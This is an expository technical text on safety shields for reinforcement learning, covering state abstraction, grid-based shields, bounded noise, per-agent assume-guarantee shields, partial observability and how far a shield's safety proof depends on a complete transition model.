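Suppose a passage consists of ten tiles and the robot moves forward one tile at a time. If the designer merges the tiles into one state, "forward" can either keep the robot in the passage or take it out at the far end. The merged system then has a run in which the robot enters the passage and leaves it one step later, which the real robot cannot do. A system that contains every real transition, and perhaps some that cannot occur, is called an over-approximation.

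### Extra outcomes and extra actions

At worst, extra outcomes make a shield too strict, as in the earlier example of the railing the designer didn't know about. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling prove that if every run of a transition system is safe, every run is still safe after transitions are removed, because each remaining run was also a run of the original system. A shield that rules out every unsafe run in an over-approximation therefore rules out every unsafe run in the real system.

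Merging can also add actions, and these can make a shield unsafe. Suppose the designer merges the Corridor and the Ledge into one state, Out:

| Action in Out | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| slow | Dock, Out |
| fast | Dock, Out |
| retreat | Out, Fallen |
| stay | Out, Fallen |

This system contains every real transition, and the Dock and Out are both safe. "Slow" and "fast" lead only to these two states, so the algorithm removes neither state and the shield allows both actions. The real robot can then hurry onto the Ledge, where "slow" and "fast" do not exist and the shield forbids the only two actions available there. This creates a dead end in the real system, so the result about fewer transitions doesn't help here.

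A coarse system therefore has to meet two conditions. Let $H(s)$ be the group that contains the real state $s$. For every $s$ and every action $a$ that the coarse system enables in $H(s)$:

- $a$ must be enabled in $s$ itself.
- For every real next state $s'$ of $a$ in $s$, the coarse system must contain the transition $(H(s), a, H(s'))$.

Reissig and colleagues call this kind of relation a feedback refinement relation. They connect it to the principle of "accepting more inputs and generating fewer outputs", which here means that the real system accepts every action the coarse system accepts and produces only outcomes the coarse system can also produce.

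Under these conditions, a shield $\hat\sigma$ for the coarse system gives a shield $\sigma(s) = \hat\sigma(H(s))$ for the real one. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states this result for safety controllers. The proof is by induction. If the robot is in a winning group, the shield allows at least one action, the robot can perform every allowed action, and every possible outcome is again in a winning group.

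For the delivery robot, the first condition lets Out enable only actions that the Corridor and the Ledge share. They share none, so the algorithm removes Out and the shield keeps the robot waiting at the Dock. This is safe but useless, so the designer should keep the Corridor and the Ledge as separate states.

### Alternating simulation

Computer scientists often compare two systems by simulation, a relation that Robin Milner introduced in 1971. One system simulates another if it can match every step that the other takes. The system with the merged state Out meets this condition because it can match every real step of the robot, but the condition doesn't account for who chooses each step.

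Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, point out that under ordinary simulation a component can pass by constraining its environment, for instance by refusing some of its inputs. Their alternative, alternating simulation, separates the choices of a component from those of its environment. They define it by a game between two players, here called the challenger and the defender. For a real robot on the Ledge and a coarse system in Out, one round could go like this:

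1. The challenger picks an action in the coarse system, such as "slow".
2. The defender picks a real action to stand in for it, which has to be "retreat" or "stay".
3. The challenger picks a real outcome of that action and chooses Fallen.
4. The defender needs a matching outcome of "slow" in the coarse system, but "slow" leads only to the Dock or Out.

The defender loses, so the real robot cannot do everything it can do in the coarse system. If the defender can keep going forever, alternating simulation holds, and the learner can enforce in the real system whatever it can enforce in the coarse one. Alur and colleagues show that a program can check the relation in polynomial time for finite systems.

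Alternating simulation lets the defender answer with a different action from the challenger's. A coarse action "move" could stand for "go" at the Dock and "slow" in the Corridor. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) confirms that any controller for the coarse system can then be turned into one for the real system, but it also notes practical drawbacks, two of which Reissig and colleagues describe. The translated controller needs the exact real state, which sensors rarely provide, and it must store the whole coarse system, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

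Feedback refinement avoids both problems by requiring the same action in both systems. The controller then needs only the group that the real state belongs to. A shield can therefore look up the group and read off the allowed actions. A designer can satisfy the condition on enabled actions by modelling every action as available in every state, as *On Abstraction-Based Controller Design With Output Feedback* (2020) does.

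### Grids for continuous states

The most common way to group continuous states is to lay a grid over them and treat each cell as one state. Let $\delta(s, a)$ be the set of possible next states after action $a$ in state $s$. For an MDP, this is the support of the distribution over next states. In a continuous space, the support is instead the smallest closed set that contains the next state with probability 1. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues apply the rule for merged states to the cells, so the possible next cells of $C$ under action $a$ are

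$$\mathrm{Post}(C, a) = \{C' \mid C' \text{ contains a point of } \delta(s, a) \text{ for at least one } s \text{ in } C\}.$$

The algorithm for finite systems then works on cells. It starts with the cells that lie entirely inside the safe set $\phi$ and ends with the largest set $W$ that satisfies

$$W = \{C \subseteq \phi \mid \exists a \in Act : \mathrm{Post}(C, a) \subseteq W\},$$

provided that every action has an outcome in every cell. The shield allows the same actions at every point of a cell. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* proves that the map from each point to its cell is a feedback refinement relation, so the shield is safe for the real system.

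Suppose the robot drives on a platform 10 metres long with a wall at one end and a drop at the other. Its state is its distance $x$ from the drop. "Approach" moves it 0.5 metres towards the drop and "back off" moves it 0.5 metres away. In each step, a disturbance can also shift it by up to 0.2 metres in either direction. "Approach" can therefore take the robot from $x$ to anywhere between $x - 0.7$ and $x - 0.3$. The robot can approach safely if it is at least 0.7 metres from the drop, and it can always back off afterwards.

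With cells half a metre wide, the shield is stricter. The cell from 0.5 to 1 metre includes points from which "approach" can end in a fall, so the shield forbids the action in the whole cell, even at 0.9 metres, where it is safe. The robot can approach only from at least 1 metre away. Cells 0.1 metres wide give the exact limit of 0.7 metres, but the grid then has 100 cells instead of 20. With four variables instead of one, making every cell a fifth as wide would multiply the number of cells by 625.

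### A grid with no safe cell

On the platform, the coarse grid only adds a margin of 0.3 metres. In other systems, the errors build up from step to step until no safe cell is left. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues show this with a harmonic oscillator, in this case a point that circles the origin of a plane at a constant distance. One step lasts 1.2 seconds and turns the point clockwise by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees:

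$$\delta(s) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.93 \\ -0.93 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} s.$$

A disc-shaped obstacle covers the origin. There is only one action, so safety depends only on the state. Every state outside the disc is safe forever, because the point's distance from the origin never changes.

The grid covers the square from −2 to 2 with cells one unit wide, which gives 16 cells. If the disc has a radius below 1, it touches only the four middle cells, and the algorithm starts by marking these as unsafe. The state (1.1, 0.3) lies in a neighbouring cell. One step takes it to about (0.68, −0.92), which is 1.14 units from the origin and outside the disc, but inside one of the four marked cells. The algorithm therefore marks the neighbouring cell as well. In the first round, it marks all eight non-corner cells along the sides of the square for the same reason. The four corner cells can reach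 these eight, so the algorithm marks the corner cells in the second round, and no safe cell remains.

The mistake arises because the grid system doesn't record where in a cell the point is. A real point that enters one of the four middle cells near the cell's outer corner stays clear of the disc. But in the grid system, the opponent can treat the point as if it were anywhere in the cell, including inside the disc.

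A finer grid could solve the problem, but a change of coordinates solves it with less computation. In polar coordinates, the state is an angle $\theta$ and a distance $r$ from the origin. A step changes $\theta$ but not $r$, so a point stays in its row of cells. The obstacle occupies the rows with small $r$, and a point in any other row cannot enter them. The only unsafe cells are therefore those that the algorithm marks at the start.

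The method works with any transformation $f$ of the state space. To find the successors of a cell in the new coordinates, the program maps the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the real dynamics and maps the result forward again:

$$\delta_T(C, a) = f(\delta(f^{-1}(C), a)).$$

The resulting shield is safe in the original system for every choice of $f$. If $f$ maps several original states to the same new coordinates, the successor set must cover all of them, so the shield may be stricter than necessary.

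Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated systems, with transitions that a program estimated by sampling:

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

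The satellite problem is the oscillator problem with two more actions, which move the satellite inwards and outwards. For the ball, which the agent must keep bouncing, mechanical energy replaces height because it stays constant while the ball is in free fall. The grid sizes were chosen by eye so that the two shields for each system looked alike, and neither shield was strictly more permissive than the other.

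They knew of no useful constant for the pole. A grid of 20 × 20 cells in the original coordinates left no safe cell, so they stopped the algorithm after three rounds to get a rough outline of the safe region. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of this region and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to the curve. In the new coordinates, 400 cells were enough. They also left out the cart's position and speed, because the safety property concerns only the pole.

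A poorly chosen grid can also hurt learning. In the satellite task, where the agent collects rewards by visiting targets, a learner that used the original coordinates reached a return of 1.499 with the transformed shield and 1.123 with no shield, but only 0.786 with the shield from the original grid. The paper doesn't report how much returns varied between training runs, so the exact differences may partly reflect chance.

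### Noise without limits

The platform example assumes that a disturbance never exceeds 0.2 metres. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal (Gaussian) distribution instead, which gives every interval on the number line a positive probability, so the support of the next state is the whole line. Every action in every cell then has a transition into the drop, and the first round removes every cell, leaving none that the shield can treat as safe.

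This happens even if the noise is tiny. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 centimetre and the robot backs off from a point half a metre from the drop, ending up 1 metre away on average. To fall, it would need a disturbance of 100 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-2174}$. The induced system still includes this transition because its probability is positive.

A finer grid or a change of coordinates cannot help, because the result is correct for the MDP. On a platform of limited length, the chance of a fall at each step is at least some fixed positive number, so a robot that runs forever falls with probability 1. If that seems absurd, the problem is the noise model or the demand for zero risk.

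Zero-risk methods usually assume that the noise is bounded. Real disturbances such as wheel slip generally have a physical limit, and a Gaussian is only a convenient approximation of them. Reissig and colleagues describe disturbances, uncertain dynamics and measurement errors as sets of possible values, without probabilities. They enclose the set of states reachable from each cell in a slightly larger region, and use that region to compute the cell's transitions.

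The designer still has to choose the limit. Suppose the disturbance on the platform is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the designer assumes that it never exceeds $b$:

| Assumed limit $b$ | Smallest distance at which the robot may approach | How often a disturbance towards the drop exceeds $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.7 m | once in 44 steps |
| 0.4 m | 0.9 m | once in 32,000 steps |
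| 0.5 m | 1.0 m | once in 3.5 million steps |
| 0.6 m | no winning positions | once in a billion steps |

With a limit of 0.6 metres, the disturbance can push the robot towards the drop faster than the robot can back away, so every position is losing. A limit of 0.5 metres is the most cautious assumption under which a shield still exists. A disturbance beyond the limit causes a fall only if the robot is close enough to the drop, but the safety proof no longer covers that step.

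### One shield for each agent

When several agents share an environment, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. A joint shield would also require the agents to communicate while they act. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling instead compute a separate shield for each agent, using only the variables that agent observes. This groups together all joint states that look the same to that agent.

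Let $\mathrm{prj}_i(s)$ be the part of the joint state $s$ that agent $i$ observes, and let $a[i]$ be its part of the joint action $a$. The projected LTS of agent $i$ has the transitions

$$T_i = \{(\mathrm{prj}_i(s), a[i], \mathrm{prj}_i(s')) \mid (s, a, s') \in T\}.$$

The other agents' actions no longer appear, so the agent's shield has to prepare for anything they might do.

Projecting the joint safe set onto each agent's observations can allow unsafe joint behaviour. Suppose two robots share a bridge that can carry only one of them, and each robot knows only whether it is on the bridge itself. A robot on the bridge is safe if the other is elsewhere, but if each robot's shield treats "on the bridge" as safe for that reason, both robots may drive onto it at once. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling use a restricted projection, which counts an observation as safe only if every joint state that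 matches it is safe, so neither robot may enter the bridge.

The local shields together keep the whole system safe if each one keeps its agent within the restricted projection of its safety property and if, in every joint state, they leave at least one joint action enabled. Often such local shields don't exist, because no agent can stay safe if the others may do anything.

#### Assuming what other agents guarantee

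People deal with this problem by relying on one another, as drivers do when they trust the car behind them to brake. The assume-guarantee rule makes this precise. The designer puts the agents in an order and gives each a safety property $\phi_i$. Agent 1 has to guarantee $\phi_1$ whatever the others do. Agent 2 has to guarantee $\phi_2$ but may assume $\phi_1$, agent 3 may assume both $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and so on. In symbols, the local shield $\sigma_i$ has to satisfy

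$$\left(\mathcal{T}_{\sigma^*[\phi_1 \cap \dots \cap \phi_{i-1}]}\right)^i \models_{\sigma_i} \overline{\mathrm{prj}}_i(\phi_i).$$

Here $\sigma^*[\phi_1 \cap \dots \cap \phi_{i-1}]$ is the most permissive shield for the properties that agent $i$ may assume. The transition system in the formula is the full system without the transitions that this shield forbids, projected onto agent $i$. Under $\sigma_i$, every run of this system must stay inside the restricted projection of $\phi_i$.

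The rule is sound because the earlier agents' actual shields allow no more than the most permissive shield would. The real system therefore has no transitions beyond those that agent $i$ prepared for, and removing transitions preserves safety. The order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents could each rely on the other to prevent the same crash and neither would prevent it.

#### The car platoon

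Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling first applied the rule to a line of simulated cars. The environment controls the front car, and a separate agent controls each of the others. Each agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared once a second, and speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. All distances must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

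Without assumptions, only the rearmost car can have a local shield. Any other car may be hit from behind, after which it stops and can no longer avoid a crash with the car in front. The designer therefore numbers the cars from the back. The rearmost car guarantees that it won't hit the second, the second relies on this and guarantees that it won't hit the third, and so on to the front. Each assumption only rules out a rear-end crash, so it doesn't require a shield for the whole platoon.

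The difference in computing time was large:

| Shield | Safe distances | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, three cars | up to 200 m | stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% done |
| Joint, three cars | up to 50 m | 78 minutes |
| Local | up to 50 m | 3 seconds |
| Local | up to 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

By a rough count, if speeds change in steps of 2 metres per second and distances are measured in whole metres, a local shield has to consider about 51,000 combinations, while a joint shield has to consider about 160 million for three cars and more than $10^{32}$ for ten. The local shield needs no further computation for a longer platoon, because all the agents have the same observations and the same kind of safety property. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling reused the 6.5-second shield for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars.

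They then trained the nine agents one after another, starting with those whose observations did not depend on untrained agents. The cost was the sum of the distances between cars, so driving closer together was better. Cars that chose randomly among the safe actions averaged a cost of 71,871, while the trained cars reached 26,435. A single shielded learner that controlled all nine cars did only slightly better than random.

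MAPPO, which trains several agents together, was run without a shield and with a penalty of 1,600 for each step in an unsafe state. Its results varied widely, and its cost often exceeded 100,000 even at the end of training, mainly because of these penalties. Its best policy had a cost of 16,854, well below that of the shielded cars, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

#### The chemical plant

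In the second case study, ten production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. Each unit has a storage tank, and every half second its agent opens or closes three inlets. The agent cannot stop material from flowing out, and it observes only a shared timer and the level of its own tank. The flow through each open connection varies randomly between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second.

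No tank may reach 50 litres, and the last two units, which supply the consumers, may not run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee on its own that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier may deliver less than its consumer takes. It needs material from other units, which could also run out. The designer therefore requires that no unit run empty, which is stricter than the original task. The first three units guarantee this without assumptions, and each later layer relies on the layers before it.

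Two local shields, one for units with a single outgoing connection and one for units with two, were enough for the whole plant. Computing them took less than a second, while Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling judged a joint shield infeasible. Agents trained one after another reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner and 291 for the best result from unshielded MAPPO. The shielded agents therefore had the lowest cost, unlike in the platoon.

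The designer had to supply the properties $\phi_i$ and their order in both studies. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling call finding such properties "an art" and leave automating it to future work. Local shields can also be stricter than a joint one, because agents that communicate can take actions that are safe only in combination.

### Hidden states

All the shields described so far rely on knowing the agent's current state or cell. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which several states can produce. A shield can still work if it tracks every state the agent might be in.

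Suppose two corridors look the same to the robot's camera. The left corridor has a drop on its left side, and the right corridor has one on its right. The robot can keep left, keep right or drive down the middle, which is slower but always safe. If the robot doesn't know which corridor it is in, the shield allows only the middle. If the robot then sees a red door that exists only in the left corridor, the shield can also allow it to keep right.

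The set of states in which the agent might be is the belief support. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the belief support $B$ changes to

$$B' = \{s' \mid \exists s \in B : P(s, a, s') > 0 \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0\},$$

where $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in $s'$. The update needs to know only which transitions and observations are possible.

The belief supports, which are sets of original states, form the states of a new transition system. An action leads from a support $B$ to one new support for each possible observation. A support is safe if it contains no unsafe state, and an action is available in it only if the agent can take that action in every state of the support. The algorithm for finite systems then computes the shield.

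A set can be losing even if each of its members would be winning on its own. If the robot couldn't drive down the middle, it would be safe in either corridor as long as it knew which one it was in, but otherwise both keeping left and keeping right could end in a fall.

This method takes a lot of computation because $n$ states have $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets. The robot's four states have 15, but 65 states have about $3.7 \times 10^{19}$. Solvers can often avoid listing all the subsets, but in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of states.

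#### Experiments with hidden states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) combines such shields with neural-network learners. Its theory builds on an earlier result that whether an agent can meet its specification depends only on the belief support, which is the set of states the agent considers possible. Two agents with the same belief support can therefore use the same shield, even if they assign different probabilities to those states.

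If the specification only says which states to avoid, it is enough to over-approximate the transitions, which means including every possible transition and perhaps some impossible ones. (A sentence before the theorem reverses this inclusion, but the formal definition is correct.) Carr, Jansen and colleagues also wanted the agent to reach a goal eventually. This requires the exact set of possible transitions, because an impossible transition could make the goal seem reachable from a state where it isn't. With such a shield, an agent that keeps trying every allowed action reaches the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

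They tested the method on six small grid tasks, such as evading a faster robot with limited vision or crossing a field of traps without knowing the starting position. The computer needed at most a few minutes for each shield. One learner, which used a method called REINFORCE, trained for 5,000 episodes per task, with at most one violation per episode. Averaged over the tasks, the number of violations was:

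| Use of the shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The unshielded learner broke the safety rule in 63% of its training episodes. Giving it the belief support as extra information, without a shield, helped it learn but did not make it safe. The phase-out shows that a learner can pick up much of the shield's behaviour if it meets the consequences of unsafe actions gradually. Phasing out the shield doesn't guarantee safety, so it makes sense only where an occasional violation is acceptable.

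The shield also helped learners find rewards. In the field of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The effect was much smaller in the evasion task, where the shield rarely had to restrict the agent. There, the random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

#### Splitting up the hidden states

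A follow-up paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), reduces the computation needed by dividing the states into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part has its own shield, which tracks only the possible states in that part. The agent may take an action only if all these shields allow it.

Each part also includes the states just across its border, but treats them as states the agent never leaves, which can hide a danger. Suppose the designer splits the delivery robot's states into a part with the Dock and the Corridor and a part with the Ledge and Fallen. In the first part, "fast" leads at worst to the Ledge, where nothing further happens, so the first shield allows it. In the second part, both actions on the Ledge can end in a fall, so the second shield forbids both. The combined shield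 therefore lets the robot reach the Ledge, where it has no allowed action.

This is consistent with the paper's theorem about states to avoid, which proves that no allowed action leads to an unsafe state but not that the agent always has an allowed action. A designer should therefore check that every state the agent can enter from a neighbouring part is winning in its own part.

Dividing the shield saves time on larger tasks. On the field of traps with a 6 × 6 grid, computing a single shield took 1 second and the divided version took 2. On a 16 × 16 grid, the single shield took 6,314 seconds and the divided version took 1,504. On a 20 × 20 grid, the single-shield computation ran out of time, while the divided version finished in 1,605 seconds.

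Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu write that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but their table of computing times shows a smaller gain. In the interception task, a single shield could handle models of up to 9,690 states, and the divided version could handle up to 49,235, about five times as many. In the field of traps, the limit rose only from 257 to 401 states.

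## When the assumed transitions are wrong or unknown

Every guarantee so far assumes that the transition system contains every transition that can occur. If one is missing, the shield can be unsafe, and computing the shield does not reveal the omission. Wrong probabilities do not make the shield unsafe, because a zero-risk shield never uses them.

### A missing transition and a spurious one

Suppose the Corridor has a worn patch of floor, so that "slow" leads to the Ledge with probability 0.000001. The designer doesn't know about the patch and leaves the triple (Corridor, slow, Ledge) out of $T$. The shield still allows "slow" and is now unsound, because the robot has a run that ends in a fall.

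The risk of a fall from each use of "slow" depends on what the robot does on the Ledge. If it retreats, the risk is 0.000001 × 0.2, or 0.0000002. If it stays there until it falls, the risk is 0.000001. Any other behaviour on the Ledge gives a risk between these two values.

A round trip takes two uses of "slow" on average. Over a million deliveries, the chance of at least one fall is therefore about 33% for a robot that retreats and about 86% for one that stays. The shield no longer guarantees safety, but it is still worth having, because a robot that retreats makes about 2.5 million deliveries before it falls, compared with 495 for the robot that always hurries.

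Adding the missing triple restores the guarantee but leaves the robot idle. Both actions in the Corridor can then lead to the Ledge, so the Corridor is no longer a winning state, and the shield forbids "go" at the Dock. A designer who finds out about the patch has to repair the floor, accept the idle robot or stop requiring zero risk.

Now suppose the floor is sound, but the designer wrongly believes that "go" can take the robot directly from the Dock to the Ledge. With the triple (Dock, go, Ledge) in the model, "go" fails the test and only "wait" passes. The robot is safe, but it never leaves the Dock, and its expected return drops from about 33 to 0.

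The spurious transition is much easier to notice than the worn patch, because anyone can see on the first day that the robot isn't moving, while the first sign of the patch may be a fall.

The robot's model contains eleven of the 112 possible triples and treats the other 101 as impossible, but the safety proof depends on only six of those 101 being truly impossible. The proof uses only the fact that allowed actions keep the robot inside the winning states. The shield allows "wait", "go" and "slow" in these states, so the designer has to be right that none of the three can lead to the Ledge or to Fallen. If "fast" could throw the robot straight into Fallen, the shield would still be safe, because it forbids "fast". A designer with limited time can therefore compute the shield first and then check the transitions on which it depends.

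### What data can show about possibility

Observing "slow" lead to the Ledge once proves that the transition exists, provided that the sensors reported both states correctly. However many trips pass without it, the transition could still exist with a small probability.

The record does limit how large the probability can be. Suppose the transition has probability $p$ on every try and the tries are independent. The chance of not seeing it in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

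$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tries without a sighting, we can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. If $p$ were higher, the chance of no sightings in $n$ tries would be less than 5%.

| Tries without a sighting | Upper bound on the probability | Chance of missing the worn patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 90% |
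| 1 million | 0.000003 | 37% |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 5% |

The bound also shows how long a test has to be. If the robot will use "slow" $m$ times after a test of $n$ clean tries, its chance of reaching the Ledge that way is at most about $3m/n$. To keep this below 1% for a million uses, the designer needs 300 million clean tries. Even then, we would learn little about the risk if the floor wears out after the test.

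*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its confidence intervals, which cannot prove that a transition is absent. A common workaround is to assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01, a transition has less than a 5% chance of not being observed in 299 tries of the same action in the same state.

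Their own test is stricter. For each next state that the agent has seen, they compute a confidence interval for its probability. If the lower ends of these intervals add up to more than 1 minus the assumed minimum, they conclude that no next state is missing. With a minimum of 0.01 and 95% confidence for each interval, "go" passes after 368 tries that all end in the Corridor. "Slow" needs about 39,000 tries, because its outcomes split evenly between the Dock and the Corridor, and the intervals for both must be very narrow to rule out a third outcome.

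The data can't establish the assumed minimum probability, so it must be justified some other way. The worn patch violates a minimum of 0.01, and "slow" could easily pass the test while the model is still missing the transition to the Ledge.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used this method for shields that keep the probability of a violation below a chosen threshold. They compared shields that knew the transition graph in advance with shields that had to learn it, on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. Both kinds met the threshold in the tests. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often failed with small or moderate samples. When data were very scarce, the more cautious methods sometimes produced no shield. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the measured violation rates.

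### Where the transitions come from

What a shield guarantees depends on how the designer obtained its transitions:

| Source of the transitions | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's description | No violations | The expert has included every outcome |
| Simulator's rules | No violations in the simulator | For real use, the simulator must match reality |
| Reachability analysis | No violations | The equations and limits on disturbances are correct |
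| Sampling within cells | None in advance; tests can bound the risk | The tests resemble later use |
| Data with an assumed minimum probability | Risk below a threshold, with stated confidence | The assumed minimum is correct |
| Automata learned from finite data | None | |

#### Experts and simulators

In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the model comes from an expert. The agent automatically wins their game once the tank does something that the model excludes, such as losing five litres in a second through a burst pipe.

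After the burst, a shield built exactly this way counts every action as winning, so it allows all of them from then on, even if the tank still holds 50 litres. But the impossible reading also proves that the model is wrong, so an implementer can treat it as an alarm and hand control to a simple backup, or restart the shield from the measured level if the leak has stopped.

A program can also write the model. The library that Pranger and Könighofer describe generates it from a simulated grid world with a single command, and the user doesn't have to write or read it. This avoids copying mistakes, but any outcome missing from the simulator will also be missing from the shield's model. The model is in a readable format, so a user who knows the real system can still check it for gaps.

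#### Reachability analysis

A designer who has equations of motion for a continuous system can use reachability analysis to compute a region that contains every state the equations allow the system to reach from a given cell. The region may also contain states that the equations rule out.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tried this on the bouncing ball with JuliaReach, a tool that divides each control period into short time steps. With steps of 0.002, the computation took more than 24 hours, and the resulting model was so cautious that even the ball's starting state counted as unsafe. Halving the time step gave a usable shield after 41 hours.

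#### Sampling within cells

One method uses trial runs instead of the enclosing region. The program picks $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulates one control period from each point and records the cells where the runs end. If the outcome is random, it also samples the random values, or uses the worst value if the designer knows it.

Testing only sampled states in each cell can miss transitions. On the platform from the previous section, "approach" can move the robot up to 0.7 metres towards the drop. If a program tests the cell from 0.5 to 1 metre only at its midpoint, with the worst disturbance, the robot stops 0.05 metres from the drop and the program records no fall. The shield then allows "approach" at 0.6 metres, where the robot can fall. A second test at 0.6 metres would have found this transition.

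To test their shields, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues ran an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions for a million episodes. A trained agent might have learned to avoid danger by itself, which would have made the test easier. The results for the ball were:

| Cell size | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 2 min | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min | No unsafe run |
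| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 17 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h | Safe by construction |

A million episodes without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that at most about five episodes in a million end in one. (The paper's table for the ball gives a safety probability of at least 99.9999%, but the calculation supports only 99.9995%, the figure in its tables for the other systems.) This is strong evidence about the simulated ball, but it doesn't prove that no unsafe run exists.

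Another test compared the sampled transitions with 100 million random steps. With cells no wider than one unit, sampling three points per dimension captured more than 99% of the steps. A missed step does no harm if it leads from one winning cell to another.

Tests alone can miss gaps in a shield's model, as one result for an electrical converter shows. On a coarse grid, a shield built with two points per dimension passed a test of a million episodes. With three or four points, the program found more transitions and the start state became losing, so the first shield existed only because its model was incomplete. On finer grids, shields built with three or four points also passed, so the extra transitions on the coarse grid probably reflected its coarseness rather than a real danger.

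#### Learned automata

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues start without a model in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022). As the agent explores, a program records its actions and the details of its observations that matter for safety, such as the type of ground and any pits next to the agent. The program then builds a small MDP by merging situations that seem to develop in the same way. It uses this MDP to compute a shield for the next 1,000 episodes, then repeats the process with more data.

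The program also needs a rule for actions the agent has never tried. During training, it treats such an action as leaving the agent where it is. The first shield therefore blocks nothing, and the agent has to fall into some pits before later shields can protect it. For the final shield, the proposed rule is to treat untried actions as unsafe.

That rule protects against untried actions but not against unseen outcomes. If the delivery robot had used "slow" ten thousand times without reaching the Ledge, the final shield would still allow the action, whether or not there was a worn patch. The learned MDP approaches the true one only as the data grows without limit, so no finite amount of data gives a guarantee.

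Tests of the method used 24 slippery grid worlds of three shapes, with 30 training runs for each. The shields tolerated some risk and looked only two steps ahead. In the largest walled grid, shielded agents found the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not done so after 30,000. In the larger walled grids, shielded agents also fell into fewer pits. Shields made hardly any difference in the three smallest walled grids. They also made little difference in grids with slippery shortcuts, where agents found safe routes without shields.

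*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) also learns an automaton during training and reports fewer violations. Tappler and colleagues note that it assumes a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result in the same state. One try then shows everything an action can do in a state, provided that the learner has identified the state correctly. The assumption is false for the delivery robot, because "fast" may end at the Dock on the first try and at the Ledge on a later one.

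A designer may know the form of the model but not the values of all its parameters. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) presents a shield for this case that tracks past observations and the remaining safety budget. This method could suit a robot whose maximum wheel slip is unknown. It cannot compensate for a kind of event that the model leaves out, such as a fall through a trapdoor, because no parameter values would produce that event.

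### Attacks outside the model

The safety proof covers some deliberate attacks. Because it holds for every policy, an attacker who takes over the learner or corrupts its rewards can't make the robot fall as long as the shield still works. The same is true of an attacker who only chooses among the modelled outcomes, like the employee who nudges the robot whenever it moves fast.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who creates a new outcome. If somebody pours oil on the Corridor floor, "slow" may take the robot to the Ledge, as the worn patch did. The bound of $3/n$ doesn't help, because it holds only if the outcome has the same probability on every try. An attacker can break this condition by leaving the floor dry during the test and pouring the oil afterwards.

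Falsified observations can defeat a shield even if its transition system is correct. Suppose the robot on the platform is 0.6 metres from the drop, but an attacker makes its sensor show 1.2 metres. The shield looks up 1.2 metres and allows "approach", which can take the robot over the edge.

If the designer knows a limit on the sensor error, the shield can allow only actions that are safe at every position the reading might represent. With errors of up to 0.1 metres, the robot could approach only if the reading were at least 0.8 metres, instead of 0.7. This works whether the error comes from dust on the lens or from an attacker. The shields of Carr and colleagues for hidden states use the same idea. The shield no longer guarantees safety if the error exceeds the limit or, with hidden states, if the true state is missing from the set that the shield tracks.

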